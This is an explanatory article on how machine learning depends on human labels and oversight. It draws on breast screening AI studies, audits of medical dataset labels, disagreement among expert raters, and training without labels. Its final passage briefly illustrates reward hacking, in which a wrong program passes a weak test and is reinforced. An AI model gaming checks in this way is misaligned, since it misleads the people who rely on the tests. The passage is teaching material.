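# How far machine learning systems depend on human labels, oversight and correction

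## What human input does a machine learning system depend on?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program picks up a pattern from examples, so a programmer doesn't have to write out the rules. It is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), and deep learning is a branch of machine learning. Deep learning uses neural networks, which are layers of simple calculations, typically with millions of adjustable numbers (parameters). Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* that these terms are not interchangeable, since some automated medical software contains no machine learning.

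People decide what a machine learning system should predict, supply the answers it learns from, judge what it produces, set the standard for testing it, review its output in daily use, report its errors and approve changes to it. Breast cancer screening is a convenient example of all this because researchers have studied AI there in hundreds of thousands of women.

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In most European countries two radiologists read each mammogram, according to *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*. In the German programme, if either reader suspects cancer, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Suppose a company wants to build a program to do some of this reading and starts with only an archive of old images.

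### Choosing what to predict

The company first has to choose a target, which is what the program will estimate. The same pictures can be used for several targets. *DBT-DINO* (2025) tests a model for a three-dimensional form of mammography on three: how dense the breast tissue is, how likely the woman is to develop cancer within five years, and where in the image a lesion lies.

Somebody at the company has to decide whether a breast screening program should look for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. A target of "any cancer that a biopsy would confirm" includes DCIS, though some cases would never have harmed the woman. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women in Germany in a study known as PRAIM. Radiologists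 chose when to use the AI, so the researchers adjusted the comparison statistically. Screening found 1.4 cases of DCIS per 1,000 women with AI support and 0.8 without it, and 5.2 cases of invasive cancer with AI support and 4.8 without it. It is still unclear how much of the extra DCIS was worth finding.

### Labels and training

Next the images need labels, the answers the program learns from, and labelling can take a lot of work. To develop the software in PRAIM, the Berlin company Vara used more than 2 million images, labelled normal, benign or malignant from radiologists' reports, annotations and biopsies. It confirmed the normal labels by checking the women's later screening rounds. Radiologists also drew outlines on more than 200,000 of the images. *Development of a deep learning-based automated diagnostic system (DLADS)* describes a Japanese system for which 72 readers with top or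 equivalent accuracy grades marked every lesion by hand, using pathology reports where these existed. The authors then checked the marks. Even careful labels contain errors, which the program can learn.

During training, the program takes an image and gives it a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means most suspicious. The training procedure compares this score with the label and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the next score will be a little closer. It repeats this many times across the whole archive. Engineers call this supervised learning. *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a RAPS reference text for regulatory staff, defines it as learning from training data in which each example comes with a known output.

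Self-supervised learning trains a model without the known output. The model instead practises on tasks made from the images themselves, such as filling in a hidden part of a picture or matching two different crops of the same breast. It learns what mammograms generally look like, but not which ones show cancer. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a model trained in this order, first on 389,100 unlabelled mammograms and then with clinical annotations.

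Pre-training on unlabelled data reduces the need for labels but doesn't eliminate it, and the gain varies by task. *DBT-DINO* was pre-trained on over 25 million unlabelled image slices from 27,990 patients, but still needed 393 annotated scans for the lesion-finding task. The pre-training helped little on that task. A baseline model pre-trained on everyday photographs was better at finding lesions in general, although DBT-DINO detected slightly more of the cancerous ones than the general-purpose model DINOv2 (78.8% against 77.3%).

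Some outputs have no single right answer to serve as a label. If the company also wants its program to draft the written report, many wordings would be acceptable. For such outputs, developers of language models show people two versions and record which one they prefer. Lambert argues in *Preference Data* that this works largely because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The preferred draft has to be better than the other but doesn't have to be correct. Developers now also use AI models for part of this judging.

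### Testing against the truth

A program with millions of parameters can do well on its training images by memorising them. The company therefore sets some images aside as test data, which RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* defines as an independent set never given to the training algorithm.

Developers can easily fail to keep test data independent of training data. A standard screening mammogram consists of four images, and if two of a woman's images go into training and two into the test, the program may score well by recognising her breast. Zahran and colleagues warn that splitting a dataset by image instead of by patient can inflate results in Alzheimer's research. In *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, the British government asks developers to address overlap in patients, equipment and sites.

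The company also needs a reference standard, the best available determination of the truth for each test case. A biopsy serves well for women with a suspicious finding. But nobody takes a biopsy from a woman whose mammogram looks normal, so for her the truth has to come from somewhere else, and research teams have settled on different substitutes:

- *Mammography-based artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection, diagnosis, and BI-RADS categorization* counted a woman as healthy after more than two years of normal follow-up images.
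- The Swiss team behind *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* used a cancer registry to find women whose cancer came to light within a year of screening.
- For a system in Moscow, *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, two radiologists had to agree, and for benign cases their agreement was the only standard.

With a reference standard in hand, the company can count. The figures below are invented, for 10,000 women.

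| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags the mammogram | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Program clears the mammogram | 20 | 9,580 | 9,600 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the program flags, here 60 of 80, or 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy women whom it clears, here 9,580 of 9,920, or 96.6%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged women who turn out to have cancer, here 60 of 400, or 15%. A value this low is normal for screening because the disease is rare. Eisemann and colleagues put it at 14.9% for ordinary double reading in PRAIM. The rarity of the disease also makes accuracy a bad guide, since a program that cleared everybody would be correct for 99.2% of these women but would never find a cancer.

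The 20 missed cancers are the hardest number in the table to obtain, because they only show up later. In the GEMINI study, de Vries, Lip and colleagues tested an AI system on 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 2026). They could not give the true sensitivity of either the AI or the human readers, because three years of follow-up had not yet passed.

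Somebody also has to choose the threshold, the score above which the program flags a mammogram. Lowering it raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. In GEMINI, the AI at its working threshold flagged 1,345 women whom routine reading had cleared. Senior readers reviewed these mammograms and recalled 55 of the women, of whom 11 had cancer. A stricter threshold would have led to 896 extra reviews, 45 recalls and 10 cancers found. The looser threshold therefore found one more cancer but required 449 more reviews and 10 more recalls. Test results alone don't determine which threshold is better, since a hospital short of radiologists might reasonably choose differently from one with time to spare.

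### Routine use

Once a clinic installs the program, radiologists review its output. In PRAIM, the program tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" that showed an alert, with the suspect area marked, when a radiologist cleared an examination the program rated highly suspicious. Radiologists could accept or reject the alert. They saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, and these second looks led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

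People have to monitor the program as well as the patients. Before GEMINI began, the vendor recommended recalibrating the thresholds, but the hospital lacked the time and governance arrangements to do so. The AI then recommended recall for 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in older data from the same site. de Vries and colleagues could not tell whether the increase was due to chance or to a software change in the X-ray machines. A clinic that doesn't track these figures, or has no one to report them to, would not notice such a change.

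Updates to a system can also need human approval. The PRAIM software was updated ten times in under 20 months, and the AI models inside it changed three times. A regulator could insist on approving each change, but that would be slow. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a different approach in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can submit a plan of future changes with its application and then make the changes it covers without applying again, so officials approve the updates in advance and as a group.

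### Who decides the individual case

How much reviewing people do depends on how autonomous the program is. The review *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* sets out the usual distinction between a human in the loop, whose participation the system needs to function, and a human on the loop, who monitors it and can intervene. For the mammogram program, a radiologist in the loop would read every examination and make the decision, with the AI's score as advice. A radiologist on the loop would let the program's decisions stand unless something looked wrong. The program is autonomous when its output takes effect without anyone reviewing the individual case, such as when a woman gets a normal result and no radiologist has seen her mammogram.

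A system can be autonomous and still have a person on the loop, because that person may watch a clinic's overall figures without looking at any single case. In September 2026 Vara (2026) announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining examinations. A monitoring system follows each site's equipment and daily results, and returns the site to full human reading if the figures leave set limits. Vara concedes that screening programmes will not adopt the software immediately, and that some national guidelines may not yet permit it. The evidence also has a gap, because the company's main study, PRAIM, tested a different mode in which radiologists kept the final decision, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*.

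The company presents its monitoring as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require. Under the Act, the people in charge of a high-risk system must be able to monitor it, override its output and stop it, and oversight should be in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy (European Commission, *Article 14*). The Act does not require anyone to read each case. These duties apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

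A single label such as "autonomous" does not specify who sets a machine's goals, who can override it or who remains accountable. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a paper on robots in hospitals, recommends reporting these separately from what the machine can do.

### Performance, safety and accountability

One way to identify what a person contributes to a system is to consider what would happen without them. If the system would be less accurate, it depends on that person for performance. If errors the person would have caught would reach patients, it depends on them for safety. The two often go together, but average accuracy can hold steady while a few serious errors go uncaught. Accountability is a separate kind of dependence, because someone would still have to answer for the results even if they were just as good without the person.

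After the PRAIM study, Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal, 56.7% of the total. The cancer detection rate with AI support would have stayed at 6.7 per 1,000 women, to one decimal place, and recalls would have fallen from 37.4 to 32.6 per 1,000. In this rough test, the system hardly needed radiologists for those examinations by either measure.

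The system did need radiologists for safety, to a small degree. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal, and without their check those women would have been told their results were normal. The check could be more valuable than this count suggests, because radiologists may look less carefully at an examination tagged "normal". In the comparison group, where radiologists submitted their readings without the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had rated normal, nearly twice the rate. However, the counts are small and the groups were not randomly assigned.

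If the program improved until radiologists no longer found anything it missed, a clinic in the United States would not need a radiologist to read the images for performance or safety, but federal rules would still require one. The eCFR's *Quality standards* for mammography require every report to name the physician who interpreted the mammogram. That physician must have a medical licence, must normally have read at least 960 examinations over 24 months to stay qualified, and must take part in the clinic's audit of patient outcomes. None of these duties depends on how accurate the software is, so removing them would take a change in the regulation. Who would be liable if the physician relied on the program and it was wrong is a separate legal question.

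## How reliable are the human labels that systems learn from?

The German mammogram software learned from radiologists' reports, their annotations and biopsy results. Each of these is somebody's conclusion about a patient and can be wrong. Wrong labels can harm both training and testing, because developers usually test a program on the same kind of labels they trained it on.

### Where medical labels come from

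The simplest expert label comes from one clinician looking at one image. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) gives two reasons why physicians mislabel photographs of the retina. Some lesions cover only a few pixels, and some categories have no clear boundary, such as whether a photograph is good enough to grade. Clinicians also make mistakes when they are tired. *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models* distinguishes these occasional random errors from systematic errors, which lean in one direction because an annotator has an unconscious bias or has misunderstood the instructions. Systematic errors are much worse for testing.

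When several experts label the same image, they can outvote one who is careless. In VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection of 18,000 chest X-rays, three of 17 radiologists independently read each image, according to *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*. But a panel can't correct a mistake that all its members make, such as overlooking a tumour barely visible on an X-ray. When panel members disagree, some teams send the case to an adjudicator. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that the adjudicator's verdict is just one more expert opinion, since a different adjudicator might have decided the other way.

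Paying for three readings of every image is expensive, so most of the largest chest X-ray collections take their labels from reports that radiologists had already written for patient care. Software searches each report for findings such as pneumonia. *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset* names five collections that rely mainly on this method, the largest with 371,920 images, and explains that the software handles ambiguous terms, hurried grammar and hedged diagnoses poorly. The report may also omit something plainly visible in the image. *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* describes small subsets of two of these collections that radiologists labelled by hand, 1,000 reports from CheXpert and 687 from MIMIC-CXR. Because the radiologists labelled reports rather than images, their labels can reveal where the software misread a report but not where the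 report omitted a finding.

A biopsy gives more direct evidence of disease, but the needle can miss the lesion and a pathologist still has to interpret the tissue. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall but only 48% on atypia, cells that look abnormal but are not cancer.

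The remaining option is to wait and see what happens to the patient. This takes years, and some patients move away or die of something else in the meantime. Treatment can also change the outcome. Even a clear outcome can be hard to turn into a label. For example, a cancer that appears 18 months after a mammogram may have been visible in the image or may have grown since.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

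When researchers have no biopsy or outcome to compare with, they usually check whether two readers agree. The raw percentage is a poor guide because two readers would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 scans:

| | Reader B: positive | Reader B: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: positive | 20 | 10 | 30 |
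| Reader A: negative | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 scans, or 80%. Each of them calls 30% of the scans positive. If they had made the same number of positive calls but at random, both would say "positive" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of scans and "negative" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so they would agree 58% of the time. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

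kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. On one common scale, anything above 0.80 counts as "almost perfect".

Kappa depends heavily on how common the finding is. If the two radiologists had agreed on 1 positive scan and 79 negative ones, and each had still marked as positive 10 scans that the other marked as negative, they would again agree on 80%. But they would be expected to agree on about 80% by chance, so kappa would be slightly below zero. High percentage agreement is therefore weak evidence of reliable labels when a disease is rare.

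Kappa measures agreement, not accuracy. Two radiologists who learned at the same hospital to overlook the same subtle sign could have an excellent kappa.

### What recent audits found

Several teams have recently rechecked the labels in medical datasets. Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, had the language model GPT-5.4 reread 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans, and label them for 18 kinds of abnormality. Its labels matched the existing ones 96.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.884. The exception was lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), where agreement was 79.4% and kappa only 0.309. That 79.4% is almost the same as the agreement in the worked example above, but here chance alone would produce about 70% agreement.

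Some of the disagreement was over what counted as lymphadenopathy. The old labels applied the term to a number of reports that mentioned only small lymph nodes. Radiologists who reviewed samples of the disputed labels agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 lymph node cases and 72 of 97 others.

The radiologists in that audit, like the model, worked from the text of the reports. If the original radiologist had seen an enlarged heart and not mentioned it, the label "absent" would have passed the audit. Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, checked for this problem by having radiologists examine the X-ray images. Of the 2,160 studies they took from MIMIC-CXR, 1,080 showed an enlarged heart, but the collection's labels marked only 14 of those as positive. Across all the studies, the labels agreed with the experts about 50.6% of the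 time, when chance would give 50%, so kappa was 0.011.

The labelling software had mostly read the reports correctly. Of the reports for the 1,066 missed cases, 1,011 didn't mention an enlarged heart and only 55 ruled one out. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues suggest that hospital radiologists concentrate on the urgent question and may omit a long-standing condition. That is reasonable when writing for a colleague, but it makes the report a bad source of labels for this finding. The 14 in 1,080 figure is not an error rate for the whole of MIMIC-CXR, because the team built a sample with equal numbers of enlarged and normal hearts and left out patients who had been in intensive care. Kappa was higher for fluid around the lungs (0.319) and partial lung collapse (0.120), though neither value is good.

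Other audits start with cases where a model and a label disagree. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* tests a model that looks for the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Three epidemiologists rescored 84 images blind. The majority sided with the model on 6 of the 11 images where only the model had reported a parasite, but on just 3 of the 33 where only the label had. The majority also saw parasites in 5 of the 20 control images that the model and the label had both called negative. The panel may therefore have sided with the model on some of the six images only because its members were more inclined than the original annotators to see parasites.

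Error rates vary a great deal between datasets:

- In *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology*, pathologists reviewed 1,555 images of gastrointestinal tissue and agreed well with the original labels, with a kappa of 0.82.
- *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition* reports that 8 of 200 Japanese case reports (4%) needed at least one correction, mostly for omitted phrases or misplaced boundaries.
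- MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, did much worse. An AI auditor flagged 279 of its 1,047 test answers (26.6%) as likely errors, according to *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025). Reviewers agreed with the auditor on all seven of the flagged answers they checked, but seven is too few to confirm the rate.

### How label errors distort a test

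Wrong labels in a test set lower the score of a good model. Suppose a test has two possible answers, a model is truly right on a share *a* of cases, and a share *e* of the labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. The model matches the label in two situations. Either both are right, which happens in a(1 − e) of cases, or both are wrong, which happens in (1 − a)e of cases, since with only two answers two wrong ones must be the same. So:

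measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A model that is right 95% of the time would score 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86 on a test with 10% wrong labels. A perfect model would score 0.90.

| True accuracy | Score with no label errors | Score with 10% label errors | Score with 20% label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

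Label errors also shrink the measured gap between models. A true gap of five percentage points appears as four with 10% label errors and as three with 20%, which makes it easier to mistake a worse model for an equal one.

If a team knew *e*, it could reverse the calculation and recover the true accuracy. But the formula holds only if the model's errors are independent of the labellers' errors, and often they aren't. For example, if a hospital's radiologists never report mildly enlarged hearts, and 10 of every 100 scans show one, then those ten labels are wrong. A model trained on the hospital's reports can learn to call such hearts normal. It will then score 100% on test labels from the same hospital, even though it is right about only 90 of every 100 scans. A model that read every scan correctly would score 90%. The developer could not tell from these scores that the higher-scoring model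 was copying the labellers' mistakes.

In *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning*, researchers deliberately resized the boxes that mark tartar on dental X-rays. They warn that testing on noisy labels can hide the damage done by noisy training labels. A team with little expert time should probably spend it on the test set first, ideally using a better source of labels than it used for training.

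Selecting the hardest cases for a test can increase the share of wrong labels, since some images are "hard" for a model only because they are mislabeled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult non-medical images, and finds that 32% of 5,464 images had no correct label.

When a panel of experts labels the same item, its members may disagree without any one label being clearly wrong. Elangovan and colleagues work out how this affects a test that treats the majority answer as correct. If a new expert is as likely as the panel's members to give the majority answer, the expert's expected accuracy equals the share of the panel that gave it. If five radiologists split 3 to 2 on an X-ray, a sixth would have a 60% chance of being marked correct, compared with 50% for a coin toss between the two answers.

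Elangovan and colleagues used 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert that five radiologists had labelled and three others had then read. The three scored 0.95 where the panel agreed and 0.63 where it split 3 to 2. On spotting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the radiologists had an F1 score (which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value) of 0.98 on the clear cases, and both Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 were more than 20 points behind. On the split cases, the radiologists fell to 0.72 and the models scored about 0.76. An AI could therefore appear to match radiologists because the test contains many cases on which radiologists disagree. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. This would help, although a model that detected something most of the panel had missed would still be marked wrong.

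### When experts disagree about what is good

People who rate a chatbot's advice have no underlying fact to identify, such as whether the heart in an X-ray is enlarged. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses, 90 from each of four language models, to invented messages about mental health problems, including suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. After a 90-minute session to practise and discuss the scales, the psychiatrists worked independently, without knowing which model had written each response. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm, giving 8,640 ratings in total.

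The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight factors. Their intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors. A common guideline calls anything under 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the overall ICC from 0.269 to 0.525, which still counts as only fair reliability. They disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about those concerning ADHD.

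The lowest agreement was on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clearly a response set out the limits of an AI. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance-level agreement, was −0.203. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 to which Expert A gave a 4.

Interviews afterwards helped explain why the experts disagreed. Expert C gave high marks only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. More generally, Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, Expert B whether it would keep the person engaged and lead them to seek help, and Expert C whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are legitimate clinical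 philosophies, and that further training or discussion would not remove the disagreement.

Interviewing raters afterwards can make their disagreement look more principled than it was. The study is also small. Its three psychiatrists all trained in the United States, and each rated every response only once, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. The ICC also counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, even though a psychiatrist who marked everything one point lower would still prefer the same response out of any two and so produce the same preference data. A constant difference doesn't explain the ratings on boundaries, where Expert C gave nearly every response the same score and so barely ranked them. A real difference of standards is the best explanation for those ratings, but it is harder to tell for the other factors.

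The pattern is different in a much larger dataset from HealthBench, a test of AI health advice in which physicians judged whether a response met a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so few physicians can have been consistently strict or lenient. Perhaps a physician's clinical philosophy affects a narrow yes-or-no judgement less than it affects a rating of empathy on a five-point scale.

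Most of the variation (81.8%) came from neither the physician nor the criterion. Physicians may have stable differences of opinion about particular cases, or they might have answered differently on another day, and the analysis can't separate the two. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical ambiguity had no measurable effect. Giving physicians fuller information should therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, but these problems explained only about 3% of the variation. Disagreement among physicians also limits how well anyone can check an AI judge against them.

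### What averaging does

Disagreement is noise if more care, more time or better information would remove it, as when a reader gives a different answer to the same scan a week later. It is more likely to be a difference of judgement if each expert is consistent, can give a reason, and keeps the same view after hearing the others. One of the psychiatrists told Jafari and colleagues that there is no blood test for a good response.

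Combining opinions works well against noise. If three readers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. A perfect model's score on the test then rises from 0.90 to about 0.97. The gain shrinks if the readers tend to make the same mistakes, and it vanishes if their mistakes are identical.

Averaging experts' scores when their judgements differ can produce a label that none of them would defend. For example, if Expert A gives a response 4 for its boundaries and Expert C gives it 2, the average is 3. A model trained on such averages learns a compromise that no clinician chose. A majority vote at least picks a position that somebody holds, but which position wins depends on whom the developer happened to hire.

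More sophisticated methods have to make the same assumption in some form. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every comparison between two responses has a hidden true preference. Its method uses all the votes to estimate how reliable each annotator is, gives the reliable ones' votes more weight, and gives contested comparisons less weight in training, so that a 3–2 vote no longer counts as much as a 5–0 vote. This makes sense if some annotators are careless, but among the psychiatrists it could lead to people with a minority view being rated as unreliable. Huang and colleagues say that the hidden preference is a statistical estimate and is not meant to force a single correct answer, but training still treats it as the correct answer.

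Jafari and colleagues would rather ask experts to state their clinical approach before they start rating, then keep the ratings for each approach separate. A crisis hotline could then use the ratings from clinicians whose approach suits a crisis. They admit that this is harder for a general chatbot, because nobody can know in advance whether the next user will be curious or in danger. Somebody still has to decide how the chatbot should respond, and averaging the ratings makes that decision without anyone having to defend it.

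### Accurate labels for the wrong thing

A system can go badly wrong when its labels measure the wrong thing, even if the labels are accurate and everyone agrees on them. The best-known case in medicine is an American program that selected patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that the program predicted health spending and that its users treated the prediction as a measure of illness. Spending was a proxy label, a measurable stand-in for illness.

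The researchers studied 49,618 primary care patients at a large academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 White. The program used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's costs for the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the extra care. The program did well at predicting costs, in that Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

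The two results are consistent because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found a difference of $1,801 per year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They point to barriers such as transport and work, and to discrimination and mistrust in the health system. An accurate prediction of spending would therefore understate Black patients' needs. Checking the labels for errors would not have revealed this, because the spending figures were correct.

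To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a separate experiment, they trained new programs on the same hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the program predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. This increase was smaller because the simulation could use the patients' actual illnesses, whereas a program has to predict them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, mistakenly attributes the simulation's larger increase to replacing cost with illness as the label.

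The hospital asked doctors to consider patients above the 55th percentile for the extra care, which gave them some chance to correct the program. This made little difference, since 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, and 18.3% would have been if enrolment had followed the program's scores without regard to race.

Changing the label worked better. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias, with Black patients having 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients at equal scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that was trained on the same data in the same way, but to predict a combination of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

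## How much can a model learn without human labels?

Expert labels are expensive and often wrong, so developers try to train models with as few of them as possible. One way is self-supervised learning, in which the answers come from the data itself. Another is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems and a program checks its answers. Both have greatly reduced the number of cases experts need to label, but people still write most of the material the models learn from and decide what counts as success.

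### Predicting hidden parts

Language models do most of their learning by predicting the next word in existing text. Suppose a radiology report contains the words "the heart is enlarged". Given everything up to "is", the model assigns a probability to each word that could follow. The training procedure then looks at the real next word and computes a loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction was:

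loss = −log(probability the model gave to the real word)

If the model gave "enlarged" a probability of 0.10, the loss is 2.30; at 0.80, it would be 0.22. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, then moves on to the next word. Nobody has to label the text because the report already contains the correct next word.

The same idea works for images. McConnell, Vasudev and colleagues (2026), in *A computationally frugal, open-source chest CT foundation model for thoracic disease detection*, describe TANGERINE, a model trained on 98,588 chest CT scans. They divided each scan into 4,096 small cubes, hid 75% of them, and trained the model to rebuild the hidden cubes from the visible ones. The loss was the average squared difference between the rebuilt and real brightness. They then discarded the part of the network that rebuilt the cubes and fine-tuned the rest on labelled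 scans. In one lung cancer task, with only 156 cancers among the training scans, the model reached an AUROC of 0.894. AUROC (also called AUC) is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen diseased case than to a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Self-supervised training can also produce a model that does little better than chance. Mazher, Parker and Alexander (2026) compared several ways of pre-training a model to recognise Alzheimer's disease in *Towards generalisable foundation models for brain MRI*. On one group of patients, a model pre-trained only on brain scans had an AUROC of 0.517, where 0.5 is chance, and one pre-trained only on everyday photographs had 0.607. Their model, pre-trained on 142 million photographs and then on about 10,000 brain scans, reached 0.810. There were probably too few brain scans to teach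 a model to process images from scratch.

### Matching X-rays to their reports

Hospitals already store most X-rays with a written report, and contrastive learning uses these pairs. *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images* (Tiu, Talius and colleagues, 2022) describes CheXzero, a model trained on 377,110 pairs from MIMIC-CXR. One network turns an X-ray into a list of numbers (a vector), and another turns a report into a vector of the same length. Training makes an X-ray's vector similar to that of its own report and different from those of other patients' reports.

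Each training step uses a batch of N pairs, 64 in CheXzero's case. If s_ij is the similarity between X-ray i and report j, the loss for X-ray i is:

loss_i = −log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

The fraction divides the score for the X-ray's own report by the total for all N reports in the batch, which gives the probability that the model assigns to the correct report. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how much a small difference in similarity affects this probability. The procedure calculates a second loss in the same way, for picking the correct X-ray for each report, and averages the two losses.

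Suppose a batch has three reports, and an X-ray's values of s/τ are 2 for its own report and 1 and 0 for the others. The probability of the correct report is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the correct report's value from 2 to 4, its probability rises to 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.07.

The formula treats every other patient's report as a wrong answer, even when that report would also fit the X-ray. Two patients with clear lungs may have nearly identical reports, but training still pushes each one's X-ray away from the other's report.

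To look for a disease, CheXzero checks which of two phrases, such as "consolidation" and "no consolidation", better fits an X-ray. It can therefore look for a finding that nobody labelled. On 500 test X-rays, it had an average AUC of 0.889 across five conditions, compared with 0.931 for the best model trained on labels. Its average performance did not differ significantly from that of three radiologists. On X-rays from another country, for three of eight findings it beat a model trained on labels, but it was well behind on pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung (0.766 against 0.873).

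Tiu and colleagues still needed a labelled validation set to choose CheXzero's settings and thresholds. They point out that the model can't be expected to recognise a disease the reports never mention. Omissions from only some reports seem to do less damage. Radiologists often leave an enlarged heart out of the reports in MIMIC-CXR, yet the model had an AUC of 0.906 for that finding. It may be able to rank X-rays correctly as long as reports mention an enlarged heart more often when there is one.

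### Rewards from automatic checks

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an attempt and receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned the board game Go this way by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It needed no expert to judge its moves because the rules determine who wins. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, even though that version had also learned from human games.

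Programming problems can work in a similar way, but the reliability of the reward depends on how well the tests catch wrong programs. Suppose a model must write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the only test is that [3, 9, 2] must give 9. A correct function passes and earns a reward of 1. But a function that always returns the second number also passes, and training would reinforce it just as strongly. Adding a second test, that [7, 1, 4] must give 7, catches the mistake.

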